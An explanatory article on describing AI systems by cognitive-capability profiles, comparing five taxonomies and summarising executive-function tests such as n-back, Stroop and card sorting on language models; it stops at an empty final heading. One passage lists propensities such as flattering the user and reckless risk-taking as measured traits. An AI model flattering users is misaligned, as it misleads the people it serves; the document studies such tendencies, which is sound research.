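# Profiling AI systems by cognitive capability: executive function, memory, spatial understanding and social cognition

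## What is a cognitive capability, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A cognitive capability is an ability that a system can apply to many tasks. Examples are planning a sequence of steps, holding information in mind, working out where objects are and judging what another person believes. Researchers cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from test performance, as psychologists do with human memory or reasoning. In 2025 and 2026 several groups of psychologists and computer scientists proposed describing artificial intelligence (AI) systems by a capability profile, which lists a system's estimated level on each of several capabilities. They mainly have in mind large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer.

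Benchmark scores are a more familiar way to describe an AI system than cognitive capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a system gets right. Scores are easy to produce and rank, but they are a poor guide to what the system will do on a new task, because a percentage does not show which items the system failed or what those items had in common.

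### Performance, capability and propensity

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between performance and capability with the example of a high jumper. If we know only that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts, we know how they performed on one particular set of bars. That is very little, because the bar may have been at one metre or at two. The height the athlete can reliably clear is a capability, and we can use it to predict results at heights they haven't tried. For example, if they reliably clear two metres and reliably fail above that, we can predict that they will fail at three.

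The analogy is simplistic, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, and it makes AI testing look easier than it is. A bar makes one demand, while a written question may require vocabulary, memory and reasoning together. Anyone can also measure a bar's height without knowing who has cleared it. If the only evidence for a capability is that a system passed certain items, using the capability to explain those passes is circular. The explanation becomes informative when someone rates the items' demands independently of the system's results, and when the resulting capability estimate predicts results on new items.

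A system can have a capability and still fail an item that tests it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Sometimes the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the task description or the grading tests for 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are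 also broken.

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, interpreting a score as a capability requires a theory of what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators seldom state theirs. A plain average treats every question as equally informative and every mistake as random noise around a true level. Jo and Wilson find this somewhat reasonable for people, but it fails systematically for language models. Rewording a question, adding a distracting sentence or changing the format can shift the result, and a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question.

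A capable system may also fail because of its tendencies, which researchers call propensities. Examples are taking risks, flattering the user and answering when unsure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It finds the best allocation when those factors are absent but may miss it when they are present.

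More of a capability is never worse, so the chance of success on an item rises along an S-shaped curve as the capability increases. A propensity, such as risk-taking, has a hill-shaped curve because both too little and too much can do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10, so only a system between those extremes picks the best option. Their model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge of the acceptable range and one falling at the upper edge. If the upper edge is moved to infinity, the model reduces to the ordinary capability curve.

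They tested the model on six families of language models, after pushing each towards or away from four tendencies. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. A capability profile therefore covers only part of what determines behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added rating scales and test items for further traits. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves propensities out of its profiles and calls for separate tests of them, because they affect how safe and reliable a system is in use.

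### Constructs, validity and contamination

A cognitive capability is what psychologists call a latent construct, a quantity that can't be observed directly. One example is working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds. Suppose someone can repeat five digits backwards but not seven, and also loses track of a sum that requires carrying two digits. A psychologist proposes working memory as a single quantity that explains both failures and predicts others, such as trouble following a long spoken instruction.

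A test may not measure the capability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which it does, and so the degree to which its scores support claims about that capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems that evaluators use to test multi-step reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, so a system that reasons well but multiplies badly will score low, and anyone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning will look for the wrong weakness. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more care when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning in general. The choice of problems also limits the claims a score can support. Examiners who forbid calculators pick numbers that keep the arithmetic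 easy, so a good result on such an exam does not predict success with larger numbers.

Their wider review used 29 expert reviewers and covered 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside those conferences, so it may not describe current practice in industry.

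Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to letting students see the questions and answers before an exam. When the company tested whether three models had memorized SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the reference repair, including line numbers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination can raise scores. A small language model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after extra training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% when the extra training instead used a mixture that contained the benchmarks' full contents three times over.

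Tests from human psychology are especially vulnerable because they are short and widely published. Prunty and colleagues give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. A model may do well on a theory-of-mind test by matching the question to similar ones in its training data, then fail in a situation that resembles none of them.

### How psychologists model human abilities

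Psychologists have been inferring abilities from test scores for over a century, and their main tool is factor analysis. Suppose several hundred adults take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, map reading and mental rotation (deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles). A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Here is an invented set of results.

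| | Vocabulary | Reading | Map reading | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Map reading | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Mental rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The two verbal tests also correlate more strongly with each other than with either spatial test. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce such a pattern. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly it depends on that factor, and a factor shared by two tests should add the product of their loadings to their correlation. Suppose every test loads 0.6 on one general factor. This contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to every correlation, which fully accounts for the correlations between verbal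 and spatial tests. The correlation between the two verbal tests is 0.25 higher, as is the correlation between the two spatial tests. A verbal factor and a spatial factor with loadings of 0.5 explain this difference, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A model without a general factor also fits the table. If each test loads about 0.78 on its own verbal or spatial factor, and those two factors correlate at 0.59, the products are again 0.61 and 0.36. We therefore can't tell from the table alone whether a general ability exists or whether verbal and spatial ability merely tend to occur in the same people. Larger sets of tests narrow the choice, but psychologists still argue about it.

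The most widely used map of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy of three levels. The general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, is at the top. The second level has about eight broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The third has more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*.

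The joint name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated it in 1999 for practical reasons, as an umbrella for similar theories. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction that matched nothing in the brain. Carroll suspected it had a biological basis, but conceded in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact". The list of broad abilities also does not fully match the categories used in the rest of psychology. *How do we measure attention?* points out that CHC has no broad ability for attention, which instead appears in several places under reasoning, working memory and speed.

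The most important fact about CHC for anyone applying it to machines is that psychologists built it from differences among people. Two tests can correlate only if some people score higher than others, so an ability that every adult had to the same degree would produce no factor, however much everyone relied on it. The structure may not even describe an individual person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* followed 101 young adults who performed nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. How a person's scores rose and fell together from day to day varied from one individual to another and differed greatly from the usual pattern between people. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them.

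### Uneven ability in AI systems

Employers usually compare job applicants on the skills that vary between them and assume that all of them can recognise a chair or follow a conversation. Prunty and colleagues think this approach works reasonably well for adult humans but fails for AI systems, which don't share our evolutionary history or development. A language model may hold more factual knowledge than any person and still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in a cluttered visual scene.

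This unevenness is commonly called "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI assistance improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. People misjudge AI on similar-looking tasks because they expect a performer who managed one to manage the next. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this mistake to abilities that AI lacks. For instance, people monitor their own work and can recover from a slip, and observers wrongly assume that a machine will do the same.

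A single total can hide such a gap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts CHC into ten equally weighted areas to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A user who needed a system to remember last week's instructions could not have learned from the total whether GPT-5 would do so.

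For the same reason, Prunty and colleagues argue that a somewhat weaker system is easier to use than a stronger one if its failures can be traced to identifiable task demands and the stronger system's failures look random. Users of the weaker system can decide in advance which tasks to leave to people. When failures are unpredictable, users must check everything or accept a risk they cannot estimate.

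Jaggedness is compatible with high correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes AI benchmark scores as highly correlated, even across different subjects, which might reflect a general factor or simply developers working on many subjects at once. If each new generation of models improves on nearly everything, scores will correlate across models even if all of them lack the same basic ability, because a gap that every model shares doesn't make their scores differ.

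## Which capabilities do the main taxonomies list, and how do they group them?

A capability profile can only show gaps in what its designers chose to measure. If they leave out long-term memory, a system with none will look complete. Every profile therefore depends on a taxonomy, which is a list of capabilities sorted into groups. Researchers and policy bodies published five prominent taxonomies for AI in 2025 and 2026. They share many terms but differ in length and grouping, largely because their makers had different reasons for including a capability.

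### Lists for measuring progress towards human-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people keep moving the standard as AI systems meet it. The 33-member group includes the CHC specialist Kevin McGrew. They included abilities that are broad abilities in CHC and are mental rather than physical. The resulting ten components are each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. On their website, they group the ten into acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output.

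Hendrycks and colleagues' list differs from CHC in several places. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses McGrew's longer version of CHC, which has 16 broad abilities instead of about eight, and counts six physical or sensory abilities that the list leaves out. The list still tests a physical skill, since one point of its speed score depends on how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. It also splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in McGrew's version, into two components. It awards three points for generating images and videos, although people usually need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture.

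*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made in adapting and weighting the tests. The long record of research behind CHC therefore lends some support to their list of abilities, but none to the equal weights.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also wanted to measure progress towards AGI, but they drew on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic:

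- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, which direct thought and action towards a goal

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once.

Burnell and colleagues included a faculty if research on people suggests that it matters for intelligent behaviour. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established how each faculty relates to practical performance. They define each faculty by what a system accomplishes rather than how, so they can compare a brain with a computer program without assuming that the two work alike.

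Burnell and colleagues leave processing speed and creativity off their list of ten faculties. They exclude processing speed, which makes up a tenth of the total score for Hendrycks and colleagues, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They propose measuring it separately, across all ten faculties. They exclude creativity because judgements of quality are subjective and the mental processes behind creative work already appear under other headings.

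### Lists for predicting results and making decisions

Prunty and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge, the Universitat Politècnica de València and a British government department, had a more practical aim. They wanted to help organisations decide which tasks to give to AI systems and which to leave with people. Their report of August 2026 starts with 18 capabilities, 15 of them in four families:

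- **Memory:** episodic memory (past events), semantic memory (facts), procedural memory (how to do things) and prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned).
- **Executive control:** working memory, attention and inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or adapting to change) and planning.
- **Object and space understanding:** perception and pattern recognition, functional perception (seeing what something could be used for), spatial reasoning and navigation, and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight).
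- **Social and communicative:** theory of mind, emotion perception and empathy, and language.

The remaining three are mental simulation, metacognition and causal reasoning. Prunty and colleagues call these domain-general and assign them to no family, because tasks of every kind draw on them.

Prunty and colleagues included only capabilities that had a basis in psychology or cognitive science and were relevant to work in general. They excluded the specialist skills that make one employee better than another, so existing catalogues of work did not suit them. O\*NET, a large database of occupations, concentrates on the skills that distinguish workers and covers little of what all adults can do. An older inventory by the psychologist Edwin Fleishman is closer to what they needed, but many of its entries are physical. Each definition in their list is a single plain sentence, because 410 ordinary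 employees had to understand the list and use it to describe their own jobs. Prunty and colleagues later dropped two capabilities that raters could not score consistently and merged most of the others, which left eight.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", also has 18 entries, though not the same ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced it to explain why a system passes or fails a test item and to predict its results on new ones. Because the aim is prediction, the list includes factors that make an item harder but are not abilities.

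Eleven of the entries are capabilities: attention and search, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction and learning, three aspects of metacognition, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatio-physical reasoning. Five more are areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The last two, atypicality and volume, are "extraneous". Atypicality measures how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in books or on websites, which helps to detect contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy sums require no more arithmetical ability than one, but there are more chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number records how hard an item is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

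Zhou and colleagues took their capabilities from a 2019 taxonomy of 14, which was designed to use terms that people would understand and that would apply to both humans and machines. They kept seven broad capabilities that suit language models, dropping auditory processing among others, and divided some of the seven further. They also propose treating two dimensions as different if someone can write an item that demands a lot of one and little of the other. Understanding minds and quantitative reasoning pass this test because a story about a character's false belief may require no arithmetic. The test is easier than factor analysis, since it shows that a question can demand one ability without much of the other, but not that a person or system can be strong in one and weak in the other.

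The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, after five years of work. The nine indicators cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each has a five-level scale. Thirty-two experts wrote the supporting chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The stated aims were for the indicators to be understandable, policy relevant and comprehensive, which are standards for the whole set more than for any one ability.

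The OECD indicators are meant to be relevant to policy, so two of the nine concern physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. A government that wants to know how AI will affect employment has to consider warehouses and kitchens as well as offices. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a follow-up in which the OECD matches the nine indicators to job requirements. The list may not be final, since Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts ten indicators in the companion volume, where the additional one is consciousness.

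### Five abilities across the five lists

The table shows where each taxonomy puts working memory, planning, spatial reasoning, object permanence, theory of mind and metacognition. Only metacognition appears in the OECD's titles, so the OECD column gives the closest title for each of the others.

| | Prunty and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues (ADeLe) | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
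|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing work tasks for AI | Measuring progress towards AGI | Explaining and predicting test results | Defining and scoring AGI | Informing governments |
| Contents | 18 capabilities: 15 in four families, three domain-general | Ten faculties: eight basic, two composite | 18 dimensions: 11 capabilities, five knowledge areas, two extraneous | Ten components of equal weight | Nine indicators with five levels each |
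| Reason for admission | Known to psychology and relevant to work in general | Important for intelligent behaviour, according to research on people | Understandable, and applicable to people and language models | A broad ability in CHC, and not a bodily one | Understandable, policy relevant and comprehensive as a set |
| Working memory | Executive control | Executive functions | None | Its own component | Closest: knowledge, learning and memory |
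| Planning | Executive control | Executive functions | None | On-the-spot reasoning | Closest: problem solving |
| Spatial reasoning | Object and space understanding | Problem solving | Its own capability | Visual processing and working memory | Closest: vision, robotic intelligence |
| Object permanence | Object and space understanding | Problem solving | None; closest is spatio-physical reasoning | None; closest is a video test in visual processing | No close title |
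| Theory of mind | Social and communicative | Social cognition | Part of mind modelling and social cognition | On-the-spot reasoning | Closest: social interaction |
| Metacognition | Domain-general | Its own faculty | Three capabilities | None; closest is a test of invented facts | Metacognition and critical thinking |

None of the four research groups puts working memory under memory. Burnell and colleagues consider the name misleading and class it as an executive function, because keeping track of an intermediate result during a calculation takes memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total and divide it by type of material. In one of their text items, a system has to add a number to a list and then reverse the list. Zhou and colleagues leave working memory out because they think it means something for people but reveals little about AI,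 perhaps because a language model can refer back to any part of the text in front of it, whereas a person forgets. Hendrycks and colleagues also count that text as working memory, and warn that developers use long inputs to compensate for missing long-term storage.

Prunty and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both class planning as an executive function. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under on-the-spot reasoning and give it one point out of 100. Their example task is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities, using only direct flights and meeting a friend in one of the cities between days 10 and 14. Burnell and colleagues also treat planning as a step in problem solving, so a system that failed to plan this trip could lose marks under two of their headings. ADeLe has no planning dimension, so a rater would have to record the trip's demands under logical reasoning and perhaps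 under the monitoring of one's own thinking.

Where a taxonomy places spatial reasoning can determine whether a system gets any credit for it. Hendrycks and colleagues test mental rotation and folding with pictures, as part of visual processing, so a text-only model will score zero there even if it can follow written directions through a building. They include one type of spatial question under working memory, such as whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. ADeLe's first version consists entirely of text, so its spatial dimension covers only verbal problems. Burnell and colleagues divide spatial abilities among the most categories, treating locating objects as perception, recalling where they were as episodic memory, and reasoning about their positions as problem solving.

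Only Prunty and colleagues list object permanence as a separate capability. It means knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight, such as a ball that has rolled behind a sofa. They draw on research by developmental psychologists, who study the ability in infants. Burnell and colleagues include it under problem solving, as a part of intuitive physics (the everyday understanding of how objects behave), along with gravity, momentum and force. Hendrycks and colleagues don't name it. In their nearest test, the AI system is shown a video and has to judge whether the scene is physically possible. We should expect this omission because their scheme descends from factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that all adults share.

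Every list that names theory of mind classifies it as a social ability, except one. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under on-the-spot reasoning, as they do planning, and make it worth two points. In their example, Mary picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know that. None of McGrew's 16 broad abilities is social, so the group had no existing category for such questions. They spread social ability across the scheme, with empathy under general knowledge and the recognition of facial expressions under visual processing. A system with weak social ability would therefore lose a few points in several components, and no component's score would be low enough to reveal the cause.

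### Where metacognition belongs

Metacognition has the least settled place in the taxonomies. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a basic faculty with three parts: knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring (such as judging how likely an answer is to be right), and control (such as changing strategy after an error). They concede that knowledge of one's own limits could count as ordinary knowledge about oneself, and that some psychologists regard metacognitive control as an executive function.

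ADeLe instead divides metacognition into recognising which information is relevant, regulating one's thought processes, and knowing what one does and doesn't know. The last two correspond closely to Burnell's metacognition faculty, but the first is closer to what Burnell and colleagues call selective attention. A system that ignores distracting details but is badly overconfident could therefore look fairly strong on metacognition in an ADeLe profile and weak in a DeepMind one.

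Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for metacognition. Their closest test is for "hallucination", which is when a model states invented facts. For example, they ask what strategy won Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. A model can pass by noticing that it knows of no such campaign, which is metacognition, or by knowing enough about Napoleon to rule it out.

### Why the lists disagree

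Much of the disagreement comes from how taxonomies decide where one ability ends and another begins. Factor analysis separates abilities when people's scores on them diverge, so Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from reasoning but have no component for social understanding. Laboratory research relies on experiments and studies of patients. For example, people with amnesia can learn a new skill without being able to remember new facts, which is one reason Prunty and Burnell both distinguish procedural from semantic memory, a distinction that doesn't require any correlation between scores.

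The remaining categories are based on practical use, not on a theory of the mind. The OECD includes robotic intelligence because jobs involve physical work, and ADeLe includes volume because long items produce more errors. Most of the schemes mix these methods. For example, Prunty and colleagues took their capability families from laboratory research and then kept what mattered at work.

These methods answer different questions, so even the list with the strongest scientific support won't suit every purpose. An employer needs to know whether a warehouse robot understands object permanence, whether or not that ability is a factor in human intelligence. It is also an open question whether divisions found in people exist inside AI systems. Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities with no human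 counterpart.

Prunty and colleagues note that their 18 capabilities overlap substantially with the lists from DeepMind and the OECD and with the 2019 taxonomy behind ADeLe. They see this as a shared move towards testing underlying abilities. The overlap would be stronger evidence if the lists were independent. José Hernández-Orallo helped write the 2019 taxonomy, ADeLe and the Prunty report, and contributed a chapter to an earlier OECD volume on AI capabilities. Lucy Cheke worked on both ADeLe and the Prunty report. Burnell and colleagues thank both of them for comments on the DeepMind framework. Some of the agreement may therefore come from one circle of researchers having similar views.

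### How grouping and weighting affect a score

Of the two groups that set out to measure AGI, only Hendrycks and colleagues published their taxonomy with scores for real systems, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). These scores are now mainly useful for showing how the scheme works.

| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
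| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten points of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Another seven points came from reasoning, where GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone.

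A system can score zero in this scheme without failing every item, because many points depend on thresholds. A model earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five tests, one of which is about reading clocks. GPT-5 received no points, but neither would a model that scored 79% on the clock test and 95% on the other four. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks rather than set fixed questions, and they let assessors use the best tests available, so two careful assessors could arrive at different totals.

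The weights are more contentious. Theory of mind contributes at most two points and planning one, so a system could fail every item on both and still score 97 out of 100. If each had its own component, as social cognition does in the DeepMind framework, those failures would be easy to see. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting lets strengths offset a fundamental deficit. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage gains nine points from its speed, although it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

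*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a similar objection and compares models under different averaging rules, arguing that a person with an extreme deficiency in one area usually functions badly overall. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten component scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of the scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside it.

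## How is executive function defined and tested in AI systems?

Executive function is the control of thought and action in pursuit of a goal. It has at least five parts, and someone cooking for guests uses all of them. They keep track of which ingredients they have already added (working memory), resist adding salt out of habit when a guest can't have it (inhibitory control), change method when the oven fails (cognitive flexibility), work out the order of the steps beforehand (planning), and return to the meal after a phone call (goal maintenance). An AI system that books a trip for someone faces similar demands, especially if the airline's website stops responding halfway through.

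Researchers differ on what else to include. Burnell and colleagues add conflict resolution, which means choosing an action when goals or information clash. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) counts logical, causal and commonsense reasoning, along with planning, as higher-order executive functions. Under a definition this broad, almost any difficult exam question would test executive function, so the five narrower parts are more useful for a profile.

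The best-known evidence that some of these parts are separate in people comes from Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*. They gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three abilities (shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting habitual responses). They used a form of factor analysis that compares structures chosen in advance, and found that three abilities fitted the scores better than one. The three abilities still correlated at between 0.42 and 0.63, so a student who was good at shifting tended to be good at inhibition too, with many exceptions.

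The students also took some of the more complex tests that psychologists use with patients. Card sorting depended mostly on shifting, as Miyake and colleagues expected. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle known as a planning test, depended mostly on inhibition, probably because solvers have to resist moves that seem to bring a disc closer to its destination. Even in people, then, a test may not mainly measure the ability it is known for.

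### Working memory: span and n-back tests

In a digit span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it forwards or backwards. The score is the longest list they can manage, or the share they get right at each length. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical adults manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. It also describes an experiment on six open language models, which were given the digits in the prompt. All six repeated lists of up to 50 digits almost perfectly, but the smaller ones began to fail at reversing lists of more than 15 to 20 digits.

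The n-back test requires constant updating. Letters arrive one at a time, and the player says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. In a 2-back test with the sequence G, V, G, the third letter is a match. Examiners compare hits (matches correctly reported) with false alarms (matches reported where there are none), since a player who answered "match" every time would report every real match without remembering anything. The usual score, d′, rises with the hit rate and falls with the false-alarm rate.

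In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models. In the 2-back test, where a letter is a match if it is the same as the one two places earlier, the models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. They also hardly distinguished true matches from lures, which are letters that match an earlier one at the wrong distance. The false alarms persisted in the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more.

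This is not enough to conclude that the models have poor working memory. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which models failed n-back because they had misunderstood the task. Also, 51 of the 54 models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The three that could reason first were better than people at telling targets from lures.

### Inhibitory control: Stroop-type tests

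In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the ink. Naming the ink is hard when the word RED is printed in blue, because adults read automatically. The score is how much slower or less accurate people are on conflicting items than on matching ones. People mostly slow down on conflicting items, but tests of language models usually record only errors.

Hou and colleagues adapted the Stroop test by replacing the ink colour with a written colour label. When the word and label conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The models answered with the distracting word on 38% of the conflicting items, compared with 4% for people. The gap was much smaller in the largest models. In go/no-go, another inhibition test, the player responds to one colour and does nothing for any other. The nine largest models never responded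 when they should have held back, whereas people did on 21% of those trials.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that the leading models of the time failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer, and concluded that the models' architecture lacks executive control. That is a lot to infer from one kind of failure. Longer lists also make it harder to keep one's place, and if the architecture were the limit, larger models should not have done so much better in Hou's tests. Still, Hou's models saw one item at a time, so their results don't settle what happens with long lists.

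A habitual association can also weaken a model's preference for the right answer without changing the answer it gives. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gives a familiar word a temporary meaning, for example by pairing "doctor" with "forest", and then measures how strongly the model prefers "forest" to the usual associate, "hospital". As a control, the neutral word "class" replaces "doctor". In all 11 model settings tested, the preference for the right answer was weaker with the familiar word than with the control, a difference that accuracy scores alone can miss.

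Inhibitory control remains the least settled of the five parts. Momentè and colleagues looked for an existing dataset for each executive function and found none for inhibitory control. Prunty and colleagues' raters could not agree on how much inhibitory control a test item requires.

### Cognitive flexibility: a card-sorting episode

The standard test of flexibility is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches each new card to one of four others without being told whether to go by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. Continuing to follow the old rule is called perseveration. Text versions describe the cards in words, such as "two red triangles", and give the feedback as a message.

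This invented episode is scored using the method in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). The player has been correctly sorting by colour, and the rule has just changed to shape. Each option matches the card in at most one way, so each choice shows which rule the player is following. Five correct choices in a row complete the rule.

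| Turn | Player sorts by | Feedback | Already ruled out | Perseveration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Wrong | Nothing | No |
| 2 | Colour | Wrong | Colour | Yes |
| 3 | Number | Wrong | Colour | No |
| 4 | Colour | Wrong | Colour, number | Yes |
| 5–7 | Shape | Correct | Colour, number | No |
| 8 | Number | Wrong | Colour, number | Yes |
| 9–13 | Shape | Correct | Colour, number | No |

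Turn 1 is an error but not perseveration, because the player could not have known that the rule had changed. Turn 3 is a reasonable guess. On turns 2, 4 and 8, the player follows a rule that the feedback has already excluded. The perseveration rate is the number of such turns divided by the number of turns on which at least one rule was excluded. Here it is 3 out of 12, or 25%.

The error on turn 8 also counts as a failure to maintain set, meaning that the player drifted away from a rule that was working. By turn 7 the player had made three correct choices in a row, so the scoring treats the rule as found and any later error as this kind of failure. The player made one error in the six turns after that point, a rate of 17%.

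The main score is the number of correct choices required, five, divided by the number of turns taken, 13, which gives 0.38. With cards like these, even a perfect player makes one error after each change and so scores at most 5/6, or 0.83. Average scores of around 0.8 therefore indicate almost faultless play.

Studies define perseveration differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. de Langis and colleagues count every answer that follows the previous rule. In this episode, that also gives three (turns 1, 2 and 4), but it includes the unavoidable error and leaves out turn 8. By that count, the six open models they tested perseverated on 31% to 50% of all turns. The models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, while people usually sort 70% to 80% correctly, and they became less accurate as the session went on. None could reason in writing before answering.

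### Planning and goal maintenance

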